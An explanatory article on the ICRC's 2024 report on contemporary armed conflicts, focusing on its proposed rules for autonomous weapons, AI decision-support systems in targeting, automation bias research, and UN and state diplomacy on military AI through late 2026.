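# The ICRC's 2024 report on the challenges of contemporary armed conflicts: autonomous weapons, military AI and other new technologies

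## What the report is and the law it interprets

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a Geneva-based humanitarian organization that protects and assists the victims of armed conflict. Its staff visit detainees, trace missing people, carry messages between enemies, and remind armies and armed groups of their legal duties. The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 give the organization a special role in this work. Those Conventions, other treaties and customary law make up international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how parties to a conflict may fight and protects people who take no part, or no longer take part, in the fighting.

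In September 2024 the ICRC published *International humanitarian law and the challenges of contemporary armed conflicts* (2024). It has prepared a report on this subject for every International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent since 2003, and the 2024 edition is the sixth, after those of 2003, 2007, 2011, 2015 and 2019. The Conference normally meets every four years and brings together states and the worldwide Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement. According to the ICRC (2024), the series aims to start wider reflection on the challenges and to outline the organization's own positions and plans. The 2024 edition has seven chapters on subjects ranging from nuclear weapons to sanctions. Chapter V covers new technologies of warfare.

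The report does not bind states. IHL comes from treaties that states conclude and from custom, which is practice that states follow because they accept it as law. Droege (2024), the ICRC's chief legal officer, calls states the "authors and stewards" of IHL in *Championing IHL compliance in contemporary armed conflict*. The ICRC can argue for a reading of the rules, and its long dealings with warring parties give its argument some authority, but a government can say it disagrees without breaking the law. The word "must" in Chapter V therefore carries different legal weight in different passages. Sometimes it restates settled law, such as the ban on attacking wounded soldiers. Elsewhere it follows "in the ICRC's view" and marks an interpretation that some states dispute. In the passages on autonomous weapons, it often describes what a future treaty should contain.

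### Permissive readings, and machines that repeat them

Since 2003 the ICRC has named non-compliance as the greatest challenge to IHL. In the 2024 introduction, it also argues that over several decades some states have interpreted the law's exceptions so broadly that they threaten to override its prohibitions. Belligerents too readily treat civilians as taking part in hostilities, or treat a school as unprotected because it is of some benefit to the enemy. They count military advantage generously but leave an attack's long-term effects out of the civilian harm. Some treat precautions as a policy choice rather than a legal duty. In *International humanitarian law and the challenges of contemporary armed conflicts* (2019), the ICRC had already complained of "increasing elasticity" in states' interpretations, but the 2024 report discusses the problem at much greater length. Droege accepts that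 all law needs interpretation, so disagreement over terms does not in itself trouble her. She worries about states that break the rules and then present their conduct as compliance.

The ICRC warns that if developers train algorithms on overly permissive targeting rules, civilian death and destruction will occur faster and on a larger scale. Software can apply too broad a definition of a lawful target in every attack it helps to plan, whereas an officer with the same misunderstanding makes bad decisions one at a time, and a superior may overrule some of them. The harm doesn't depend on the software making mistakes, because a system that applies a bad rule accurately still leads people to attack things they should have spared.

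Chapter V has four parts:

- cyber operations, information operations and other digital threats;
- autonomous weapon systems;
- AI in military planning and decision-making;
- military operations in outer space.

The ICRC's 2019 report addressed the same subjects more tentatively. On autonomous weapons, it asked for "internationally agreed limits" but left much of their content open, including how much supervision and predictability to require and how to limit targets, time and area. It suggested that the principles of humanity "may demand" bans on some types. The ICRC settled on a position in 2021, and the 2024 report repeats it as a call for binding rules, with two outright prohibitions and a set of restrictions. On AI, the 2019 report covered robotic hardware, cyber warfare and decision-making, and mostly offered a general "human-centred approach". The 2024 report concentrates on tools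 that advise commanders and gives the ICRC's views on which tasks do and do not suit them.

### The rules Chapter V relies on

Most of the basic rules, none of which was written for computers, appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The ICRC considers the core rules binding as customary law even on states that have not joined the Protocol.

The first principle is distinction, under which parties may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. An artillery crew may shell an enemy battery but not the village market next to it.

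The Protocol sets a two-part test for whether an object is a military objective. The object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralization must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". In the ICRC's examples, barracks and enemy weapons qualify by nature, and their status rarely changes. A hill may qualify by location, a bridge by purpose when enemy forces are about to cross it, and a hotel by use while troops are sleeping there. Once the troops leave with no plan to return, the hotel becomes a civilian object again. Much of the chapter's argument about autonomous weapons depends on this difference between targets whose status is stable and targets whose status can change.

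An attack on a lawful target can still be unlawful. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Destroying a single supply truck by bombing the crowded clinic beside it would fail that test, even though the truck is a military objective. Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, and the ICRC insists that nobody can reduce the comparison to a formula.

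Precautions in attack require the attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target and to avoid or reduce civilian harm, including through the choice of weapon and timing. The attacker must also give a warning where possible and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. For example, a commander who can delay an attack on a munitions factory until the workers have gone home for the night should do so.

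The remaining rules concern people, whose status can change within seconds. A combatant who is hors de combat, or out of the fight through surrender, wounds, sickness or capture, is no longer a lawful target. A soldier who has dropped his rifle and raised his hands is protected, whatever he did a minute earlier. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Soldiers may shoot at a farmer who is laying a roadside bomb for the enemy, but not at a neighbour who is only watching. If a person's status is in doubt, IHL requires the attacker to treat that person as a civilian.

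### Checking a weapon before anyone uses it

All of these rules govern conduct in war, while Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a check beforehand. A state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". For example, before buying a gun that fires by itself at incoming missiles, a navy would have to ask whether the gun might also fire at an airliner, and in which waters it could safely be switched on.

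The scope of this duty is less clear than its wording suggests. Article 36 binds only parties to the Protocol, and it does not prescribe a review procedure or require states to publish the results. The ICRC derives a wider duty from the general obligation to ensure respect for the law, in Article 1 of all four Geneva Conventions, and it reported in 2019 that some states agree. States have also set up review procedures without being bound by the Protocol. Sweden and the United States did so in 1974, three years before it existed, and the United States has never joined it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) still treats the duty's customary status as a question to examine, along with who must conduct reviews and what they must cover.

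In its 2019 report, the ICRC held that weapon reviews should cover software, even software that only supports decisions about using a weapon. Machine learning makes these reviews harder because a reviewer has to foresee how the weapon will behave, and a system that learns may behave differently later. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper that develops the 2024 report's arguments, therefore calls for a new review whenever learning changes how a weapon selects or engages targets. The paper also acknowledges that states disagree about what existing law requires of autonomous weapons, so two states could honestly review the same weapon and reach opposite results.

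In 2006, well before the current generation of AI, the ICRC published *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* to help states set up reviews. The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict*, an undated commentary from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, described an update as "on the way". In August 2026 the ICRC's publications page still offered the original guide, and there is no sign that a new edition had come out by early December.

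### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

The chapter separates two kinds of system that public debate often conflates. One is the autonomous weapon system, which, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Its sensors detect heat, movement, shape or a radar signal, and it strikes when the readings match a target profile, a general pattern that represents a type of target. For example, some warships carry a close-in gun that can work this way. Once a sailor switches it on, an approaching missile triggers it. The gun meets the definition because it fires without further approval, even if the sailor can interrupt it.

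This definition does not require AI. The ICRC counts mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons because a footstep or a passing vehicle triggers them and no person picks the victim. The definition excludes a missile that steers itself towards a target its operator has already chosen, because autonomy in navigation or in "locking on" does not determine what the weapon hits.

An AI decision-support system uses AI to give military decision-makers analyses, recommendations or predictions. It might, for example, scan hours of drone footage and mark vehicles that look like rocket launchers. An officer then decides whether to attack any of them, and with what weapon. The software applies no force, so the proposed rules on autonomous weapons would not cover it. The ICRC addresses its risks in separate advice.

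A remotely piloted drone belongs to neither category, because its pilot chooses the target and fires, however far away. According to the ICRC, armed drones and loitering munitions (which circle over an area before they dive at a target) were generally still under remote control or guidance in 2024, but a software update or a change in military doctrine could easily turn them into autonomous weapons. This complicates regulating the hardware, because two drones from the same production line can fall on different sides of the definition.

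### What states adopted

The 34th International Conference met in Geneva in October 2024, a month after the report came out. Neither of its two resolutions on IHL endorses or cites the report, though both touch on its themes.

Resolution 1, *Building a universal culture of compliance with international humanitarian law* (2024), demands that all parties to conflicts obey IHL and urges states to build it into military training, planning and decision-making. Its preamble stresses interpreting IHL in good faith, which is close to the report's general argument. The resolution does not mention autonomous weapons or AI.

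Resolution 2, *Protecting civilians and other protected persons and objects* (2024), concerns information and communication technologies in armed conflict and is much closer to Chapter V. States and the Movement agreed that the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions also serve to protect civilians against the risks of malicious digital activity. They called on warring parties to protect civilian infrastructure that serves several countries, including undersea cables and orbital communication networks. The resolution also records a "diversity of views" on how IHL applies to digital operations and calls for further study, so it does not settle whether the ICRC's more contested readings are correct. It mentions AI once, in a preamble paragraph warning that AI may increase the speed, scale and harm of malicious digital activity. It does not address autonomous weapons or AI advice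 to commanders.

Participants at the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent discussed autonomous weapons in a side session on 29 October. The conference's *Summary Report of Commission and its Spotlight Sessions* records deep concern among participants about the unconstrained development of these weapons and about the lack of progress towards a treaty. The recommendations from the closing plenary include an urgent call for political leaders to negotiate new law. The summary report is a record of discussion and does not have the standing of an adopted resolution.

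Work on new technology has continued in the Global IHL Initiative, which Brazil, China, France, Jordan, Kazakhstan and South Africa launched with the ICRC in 2024 to increase political support for the law. The organizers of the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent named the initiative as one place where states could build on Resolution 2 and reach shared understandings about digital operations. Its main product so far is the *Declaration on Preserving Humanity in War* (2026), which a conference in Jordan adopted on 7 December 2026 on behalf of all 133 states that have joined the initiative.

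Xinhua's *High-level conference in Jordan adopts declaration on upholding laws of war* (2026) reports two commitments on technology: military uses of AI must remain under human control, and states will take a human-centred approach to developing and using them. It is significant that so many governments, including China's and France's, endorsed the first, but agreeing on what it means is harder. The ICRC had already observed in 2019 that states accept the importance of human control but differ on what it means in practice. According to Xinhua's summary, the declaration also treats implementation, rather than a lack of legal protection, as the main problem of IHL. The ICRC takes the same position on most of the law, but it holds that existing rules do not have all the answers for autonomous weapons and that states need to write new ones.

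## The ICRC's case for new rules on autonomous weapons

Chapter V's argument about autonomous weapons starts from the fact that IHL places its duties on people. Those who plan, order or carry out an attack must judge whether it is lawful, and they remain accountable for that judgement. The ICRC objects when supporters of autonomous weapons describe the machine as making a decision, because a person always decides to launch the attack and what the sensors and software do afterwards is a technical process.

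The ICRC relies on the same point to answer the claim that machines will obey the law better than soldiers do. A weapon has no legal duties, so the ICRC calls it a false equivalence to compare a person's decision with a machine's process. It would instead compare a person who uses an ordinary weapon on a target she has chosen with a person who uses an autonomous weapon without choosing the specific target. In its May 2021 position, the ICRC (2021) argued that the user of the autonomous weapon will find it harder to foresee and limit the effects of the attack. It also rejected claims that autonomous weapons are more precise, because the user knows less about what the weapon will eventually hit.

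### Judging every possible strike in advance

An autonomous weapon strikes when an object or person matches its target profile. The person who activates it does not choose, and will probably not know, which object or person that will be, or exactly when and where the strike will happen. Unlike an artillery officer, who can check a particular building before firing at it, the user has no specific target to check in advance.

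The law still requires a judgement, so the ICRC concludes that the user must judge every strike the weapon could carry out. This assessment has to cover the whole area where the weapon operates and the whole time it is active, including all reasonably foreseeable changes in circumstances. The ICRC thinks that people can do this only under tight constraints. A user could assess the few kinds of outcome possible when a gun fires for ten minutes at fast objects approaching a ship on the open sea, but not the many possible when a drone searches a city all day for vehicles.

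The ICRC's 2025 position paper adds a legal argument that the 2024 report leaves out. Lawyers disagree about whether an autonomous weapon that strikes five times has carried out one attack or five, and about when such an attack begins. The ICRC holds that each strike is a separate attack and that all of them begin when a person activates the weapon. It cites the rules on mines in Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons. Several of those rules apply from when someone lays the mine, not from when it explodes.

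On this reading, a commander cannot normally excuse one strike that does excessive civilian harm by pointing to the military gains from others. The ICRC makes an exception for strikes that form part of a single concerted attack. If several loitering munitions attack radars to bring down an air-defence system, the commander may judge each strike's advantage in light of the whole operation. According to the paper, an attacker who picks a weapon too fast for anyone to stop also cannot excuse a lack of precautions by saying that stopping it was not feasible. If a remotely piloted drone could do the job and let its operator call off the strike, the law may require the attacker to use it instead.

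### The requisitioned taxi

The ICRC's 2024 report gives the example of a civilian taxi that an army requisitions to carry soldiers to the front line. The taxi is a military objective only while it is being used this way. In the invented timetable below, an enemy commander activates a loitering munition at 06:00 over ten kilometres of road, for four hours, with a target profile that fits the taxi's shape and heat signature.

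| Time | What the taxi is doing | Legal status of the taxi | Legal status of a tank on the same road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:00–06:45 | Carrying soldiers to the front | Military objective by use | Military objective by nature |
| 06:45–07:30 | Returning to town after the army has released it | Civilian object | Military objective by nature |
| 07:30–10:00 | Taking passengers to a clinic | Civilian object | Military objective by nature |

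The taxi has the same shape and heat signature at 06:30 and at 08:00, so the munition could strike it at either time. Cutting the running time to 45 minutes would prevent the later strikes, but the commander would have to know the taxi's schedule, and other taxis of the same model would still be at risk in that time. Restricting the weapon to tanks removes most of this problem, because a tank's status as a target hardly depends on the time of day.

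Sensors can also distinguish such targets from civilian objects more easily. In the position paper, the ICRC contrasts a profile for a type of enemy submarine, which a merchant ship is unlikely to match, with a profile for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over, which might also match trucks carrying fleeing civilians. Objects that qualify by purpose are even harder to identify, because the attacker must work out how the enemy intends to use them, and no general profile can capture that.

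A tank that stops outside a clinic remains a military objective, but striking it while patients are there might kill a disproportionate number of them. The ICRC therefore wants limits on the time, place and surroundings in which autonomous weapons are used, as well as on the types of target they strike.

### Weapons that target people

A person's legal status can change more easily than that of an object such as a taxi. A commander may correctly judge that the people in an area are enemy fighters, but some of them may be wounded or trying to surrender by the time the weapon strikes. A civilian who was taking part in the fighting may have stopped by then.

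A person's status is also hard to judge from sensor readings. The position paper describes a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If he means to sell them for his own profit, he keeps his protection, but if he is taking them to help the enemy, he loses it while he does so, though his movements might be identical in both cases. Surrender has no single agreed signal, and states disagree on whether a white flag means surrender or a wish to talk. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle may look much like one about to shoulder it.

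Attackers must also give enemy fighters a reasonable chance to surrender. In the ICRC's view, using a weapon that prevents its user from recognizing a clear surrender and stopping the attack would be denial of quarter, the crime of fighting so that nobody survives. According to the position paper, the danger is greatest with swarms or other large-scale use, which could lead to repeated strikes on people already out of the fight.

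The ICRC therefore concludes that it is hard to envisage realistic combat situations in which using autonomous weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of violations. Some uses, for instance against a sentry post in an empty desert, might still be lawful today, so the proposed ban would go further than existing law. The ICRC accepts this and notes that states have often banned weapons without first showing that every possible use of them was illegal.

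The ICRC also makes an ethical argument against what it calls "death by algorithm", which applies however well the sensors work. It argues that humans, unlike machines, have moral agency and responsibility, so if no human deliberates over a killing, nobody has made a morally responsible decision or recognized the dignity of the person who died. A soldier may also choose not to shoot even when the law would allow it, and that possibility of restraint is lost when no human makes the decision.

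This is consistent with the ICRC's insistence that a human always decides to launch the attack, because someone decided to activate the weapon even though nobody considered the particular person it killed.

The ethical argument does not by itself explain why states should ban weapons that target soldiers on foot but permit those that target a tank with soldiers inside. In 2021 the ICRC acknowledged that people who share its ethical concern do not always make clear whether the concern rules out all autonomous weapons, those that endanger humans, or only those that target humans directly. The ICRC itself holds that the concern applies to any autonomous weapon that endangers people and is most acute when people are the target. The rest of the case for treating the two kinds of weapon differently has to come from the legal argument about stable and unstable status.

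### The proposed rules

The ICRC wants new rules to prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon. The first is unpredictable weapons, which do not allow a user to understand, explain and predict how they function and what effects they will have. A user who cannot predict a weapon's effects cannot direct it at a specific military objective or limit the harm, and the ICRC compares using such a weapon to firing blind in its position paper. The user must understand the sensors, the target profile and the likely effects in the actual circumstances, including the risk of error, but need not be able to follow every calculation. The other prohibition would cover weapons designed or used to target people directly, for the legal and ethical reasons above.

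A predictable weapon that strikes only objects would remain lawful under a combination of limits:

- It may target only objects that are military objectives by nature, because their status is unlikely to change between activation and strike.
- The user must limit how long it operates and over what area, since more can change over a longer time or a wider area.
- The user must limit the scale of use, including the number of engagements. Each additional strike is another attack to assess in advance.
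- The user may activate it only where no civilians or civilian objects are present, so that it neither mistakes them for targets nor harms them incidentally.
- To the maximum extent feasible, a human must be able to supervise it effectively, intervene in time and deactivate it where appropriate. Without this, nobody could carry out the duty to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.
- Where such supervision and intervention are not feasible, the weapon must have an effective mechanism to destroy or neutralize itself, so that it does not stay dangerous after its military purpose has ended.

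### How the proposal has changed since 2021

From 2015 the ICRC urged states to agree on limits, but it left open whether these should be law, policy standards or shared practice. In May 2021 it called for binding rules for the first time. The two prohibitions it proposed have stayed the same in substance, while its proposed limits on other weapons have become firmer. The 2021 text used "such as" to introduce examples of limits states might adopt, including restricting targets to military objectives by nature and restricting use to places without civilians. By 2024 the ICRC presented both as firm requirements.

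The wording on supervision, by contrast, became less strict. In 2021 the ICRC asked for requirements to ensure effective human supervision and timely deactivation, and mentioned no alternative. The 2024 report adds the qualifier "to the maximum extent feasible" and includes self-destruction or self-neutralization as a fallback. It therefore leaves some room for weapons that operate out of contact with their users, provided they meet the other limits.

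In March 2024, the ICRC sent the UN Secretary-General its views on how states could draft the rules. It treated human control as the principle that should guide how states draft and interpret a treaty, even if the treaty does not list "human control" as a requirement.

The ICRC published its position paper in October 2025 and reissued it in an edition dated December 2025, with an executive summary and editorial updates. The paper repeats the 2024 list almost word for word and mainly adds the legal reasoning behind each item. It sets aside ethics, accountability, policing and the spread of the weapons to other users. A small change to the description of weapons likely to be unpredictable may matter in practice. In 2024 the ICRC referred to weapons "controlled by" machine-learning software, and in 2025 to those that "incorporate" machine learning, which could include a drone that uses a trained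 image classifier to recognize tanks. Both times the ICRC called such weapons only likely to be unpredictable, so a state could still try to show that a particular one is not.

The position paper also draws on earlier treaties. States restricted anti-personnel mines in 1980 and again in 1996, but most decided this was not enough and banned them in 1997. These states still allow anti-vehicle mines, which gives the ICRC a precedent for treating weapons aimed at people more strictly than weapons aimed at objects. States banned blinding lasers before any army had fielded them. The ICRC considers this the more successful model, because no army had to give up a weapon it already relied on.

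By August 2026 the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts, where states work on possible rules, had a draft text. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls this draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations, although the draft lacks two of the ICRC's central demands. It does not ban using autonomous weapons to target people, and it no longer limits targets to military objectives by nature, a restriction that earlier versions included.

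The ICRC proposed wording to fill both gaps. Its ban would cover weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" and any weapon whose target profile otherwise represents people. The quoted phrase follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine. The working paper also discusses two of the subjects that the position paper had set aside. Police forces might acquire anti-personnel autonomous weapons, although human rights law allows them to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might also acquire them.

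The ICRC has never asked for a ban on all autonomous weapons, and it tells governments so directly in its June 2026 advocacy paper, *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*.

### What armed forces do now

Many of the proposed limits match how armed forces already use these weapons. Close-in guns on warships and at military bases fire automatically at incoming missiles, rockets or mortar rounds. Some tanks carry active protection systems, which shoot at a missile just before it hits. Some loitering munitions can find and attack radars by themselves.

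According to the position paper, armed forces typically use autonomous weapons only against targets that are military objectives by nature. They mostly use them where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. Many of the weapons are fixed in place, and human operators supervise almost all of them in real time and can intervene. The ICRC also said in 2021 that most are in autonomous mode only for short periods. Mines are the major exception to these practices, and civilians have suffered as a result.

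Armed forces also have reasons to loosen these limits. An autonomous drone doesn't need a radio link that an enemy could jam, and one soldier can launch many more drones if nobody has to steer each one. The ICRC listed both reasons in 2021, and they have since become pressing in Ukraine.

The ICRC judged in its 2024 report that armed drones were generally still under remote control or guidance. That broadly holds in late 2026, but with exceptions the report did not record. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, wrote in September that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield. Both Russia and Ukraine use AI to help drones navigate, recognize targets and steer towards them. In most cases an operator still picks the target and the software then locks on to it, so the drone falls outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous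 weapon.

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of an investigation by *The New York Times*, reports that the drone had a camera and a small Nvidia computer but no antenna to link it to an operator. Investigators believe that operators set a course for a place such as a petrol station and the software then selects the final target. The Insider adds that the developers had reportedly trained the system to recognize propane tanks, and that the drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded there. Experts believe these are the first deaths Russia has caused without a human in the loop, according to Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026). The account relies largely on Ukrainian officials and specialists, though *Times* reporters saw the same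 kind of computer in two other wrecked drones.

Ukraine is testing systems that select their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea, and it may already have used one against people. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays a report that Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. The journal treats the report as unconfirmed. If it is true, the ICRC's 2025 statement that armed forces use autonomous weapons against objects rather than persons was already out of date, and by the time the ICRC's 2024 report came out, it was too late to ban anti-personnel autonomous weapons before their first use.

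More recently, Kryzhanivska (2026) reported in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that use autonomous guidance. She writes that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, but this does not establish that the drones that struck Kyiv did so.

The Zaporizhzhia drone is a borderline case under the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, because an operator apparently chose the petrol station and the software chose what to hit there. If it does count, the proposed ban on targeting people would probably not cover it, since its developers reportedly trained it to find propane tanks. Three of the ICRC's other limits would have ruled out the attack, because a petrol station is not a military objective by nature, civilians were present, and the drone had no antenna, so nobody could have called it back.

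## AI in targeting decisions, and cyber and space operations

The ICRC's proposed rules on autonomous weapons would apply only when no person chooses the specific target. Much military AI is used earlier, while people are still deciding what to attack. Chapter V describes AI decision-support systems as one of the most widespread military uses of AI, and their use has become more visible since. American forces used one such system, the Maven Smart System, to help identify targets during US and Israeli air strikes on Iran between February and April 2026, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026).

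The ICRC gives the example of a chain of software tools. An image classifier goes through drone footage and marks possible targets. Its results feed a simulation that recommends the "optimal" available weapon for each one, and a predictive model may then forecast how the enemy will respond to the attack. By the time an officer sees a plan, software has influenced the choice of whom or what to attack, and where, when and how.

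### How errors reach the commander

The ICRC warns that errors can compound or cascade when several systems contribute to one decision. Suppose, with invented figures, that a drone films 1,020 vehicles, of which 20 are rocket launchers. A classifier that recognizes 90% of launchers and wrongly flags 2% of other vehicles will list 38 targets: 18 launchers and 20 buses, tractors or trucks. A second tool uses the list to recommend a weapon that can destroy a launcher. A third predicts how the enemy will react to losing 38 launchers, although it has only 20. The officer receives a plan whose parts are consistent with each other because they all rely on the same wrong list.

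Some errors affect particular groups more than others. The ICRC mentions bias by age, gender, ethnicity and disability. For example, if most of the fighters in the training data were young men, the software may too often flag young male civilians as fighters. Machine learning can also make it difficult or impossible for users to understand why a system produced a given output. An officer might not be able to tell whether the software flagged a truck because of its launch tubes or its shadow.

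War also makes good data scarce, since each side tries to deceive the other. According to the ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), training data can quickly become less useful once fighting starts, because the enemy changes its behaviour. A model that performed well in peacetime tests may need retraining during the fighting, when its users most depend on it.

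A sceptical officer could still catch many of these mistakes, but the ICRC worries that automation bias will keep officers from being sceptical enough. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over other sources of information, and it is strongest under stress. An officer may then become what the ICRC calls a "human rubber stamp", launching an attack because the system recommended it, without assessing whether it is lawful. The officer remains accountable for that legal judgement even without having made it.

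### Evidence of automation bias

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested this with a simulated drone mission. Participants saw a rapid series of aerial images with symbols that marked enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot then gave random advice, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed with them, they reversed their answer about 58% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second. Their accuracy fell from roughly 70% to roughly 50%, no better than guessing.

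The participants were students and online volunteers, not trained soldiers, and had only a brief glimpse to compare with the robot's assessment. An officer with a second drone feed and a report from the ground would have better reasons to disagree. The experiments therefore support the ICRC's concern most strongly for decisions made quickly and with little other information.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested who is most susceptible to automation bias by giving 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task, with advice from a human or an AI system in some conditions. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to relying on it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public, but the pattern suggests that a short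 introduction to a tool might do more harm than good. It supports the ICRC's advice that users need specific training in how a system works and fails, followed by regular practice in realistic conditions.

### What the ICRC recommends

The ICRC does not object to commanders using software to inform legal judgements, but it holds that a person must make those judgements. Some armed forces, for example, already use computers to estimate how many civilians an attack will kill. A commander may take that estimate into account when deciding whether the attack would be proportionate.

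The ICRC also advises matching the tool to the task. AI works better with a clear goal, a limited number of possible outcomes and plenty of good data, so the ICRC considers it suitable for organizing an army's own supplies, planning transport or choosing between available weapons. It considers AI poorly suited to inferring why a person is behaving a certain way or what an enemy intends. A tool might reliably count the people entering a building, but it could not determine whether they were bringing food to relatives or to fighters, or whether the enemy planned to use the building next week. The ICRC wants no AI decision-support systems in nuclear command and control.

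Users should also check the output against all other available intelligence. Relying on a single system is unlikely to satisfy the law, especially when an attack is planned in advance and there is time to check other sources.

The ICRC also notes that armed forces appear to be building datasets that help them recognize targets, but it is unclear whether they are investing as much in data about people and objects they must not attack. A classifier trained on thousands of launchers and few ambulances is likely to be worse at recognizing ambulances. The ICRC wants research and money to go into closing this gap in the data.

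Better data would also make possible the benefits the ICRC sees for civilians. AI could gather public information about where people are sheltering in a besieged city, track their movements and warn nearby troops. It could recognize a red cross or another protective emblem, or help planners find the weapon that would do the least incidental harm. These uses would help armed forces meet their existing legal duty to take constant care to spare civilians.

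None of this advice comes with a call for a new treaty, in contrast to the ICRC's position on autonomous weapons. In April 2025 the ICRC told the UN Secretary-General that existing law should be the starting point for military AI, and that states could add legal instruments, guidance or policies "where necessary". It attached 16 preliminary recommendations on decision-support systems, several of which go further than the 2024 report:

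- Interfaces should let users challenge an output and see how the system reached it.
- Developers should test a system again when its purpose or function changes, or when experience in combat shows that it falls short.
- Legal reviews of these systems must take automation bias into account.
- After an operation, users should review how the system performed and how people responded to it. Armed forces should be able to suspend a faulty system until they have fixed and reviewed it.
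- Authorities that use AI in detention should keep direct contact with detainees, because staff who deal only with a screen may miss problems.

### Speed and deliberation

Armed forces want these tools largely because they are fast. A commander who finds a rocket launcher quickly can destroy it before it fires or moves. In the invented example above, an officer who spent ten minutes checking each of the 38 vehicles would need more than six hours, and by then the launchers might have gone. Sensors also produce more material than human analysts can absorb. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, write that having AI filter this material could free people to think about harder questions.

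The ICRC replies that faster operations increase the risk of miscalculation and escalation, which endangers combatants as well as civilians. It points to "tactical patience", the established military practice of pausing to let a situation develop so that commanders understand it better and have more options. To preserve this practice, armed forces will probably have to deliberately slow parts of the process.

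This reply is more convincing for planned attacks than for urgent defence. A pause does little harm when planners are choosing a building to strike next week, but a great deal when a missile is a minute away. The ICRC sets no minimum time for deliberation and does not explain what a commander should do if the enemy refuses to slow down. But speed and careful judgement do not always conflict. If software finds possible targets in minutes instead of hours, people can use the saved time to check them, unless their commanders use it to strike more targets.

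### Where decision support ends

Blanchard and Bruun divide targeting into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets, carrying out the attack and assessing the results. Autonomous weapons operate only in the third phase, whereas decision-support systems can be used in all four. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system, for example, reportedly uses mobile phone locations to alert operators when a person they have already selected as a target reaches a particular place.

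An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will attack unless something stops it. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, a person has to accept its output and act on it before anyone is hurt, so the protection depends on how well that person checks the output.

The same machine can belong to either category. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. Blanchard and Bruun therefore suggest that policymakers look at which tasks people and machines perform in each use, rather than permanently label the equipment.

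The distinction between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems matters legally because the ICRC would treat them differently. Its proposed treaty would ban autonomous weapons that target people. A commander who approves a software-generated list of people, after a few seconds on each name, would be subject only to existing law. That law already requires a genuine judgement, but an investigator may struggle to establish afterwards how much thought the commander gave each name. The ICRC also says that decision-support systems must not produce target profiles or recommendations that feed directly into weapons that target people autonomously, but this would not stop a hurried officer from approving every recommendation.

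Blanchard and Bruun write that states could add decision-support systems to the existing talks on autonomous weapons, start separate talks, or make no special arrangements. They find that the similarities and differences between the two technologies could justify any of these options, so the choice depends on what governments will support.

### Talks at the United Nations

So far, governments have supported discussion but have not begun to negotiate rules. On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly called for three days of informal exchanges on military AI for states to "further share perspectives", according to the mandate as quoted by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The UN recorded 167 votes in favour and 5 against. Russia and the United States had opposed the resolution in committee (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

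The exchanges took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, without the United States. Klare reports that many participants feared faster decisions would leave less time for informed human judgement and cause unnecessary civilian deaths. Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia firmly opposed any binding measure. Participants did not agree on which rules to adopt, but most wanted to keep talking.

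On 30 October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, adopted its third annual resolution on military AI with the support of 171 states. Nguyen (2026) writes in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* that the resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use. This could make the discussions more regular. According to GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), a commentary from a Geneva security-policy centre, there is potential for a single, more permanent forum, but the great powers' reluctance is likely to make it difficult.

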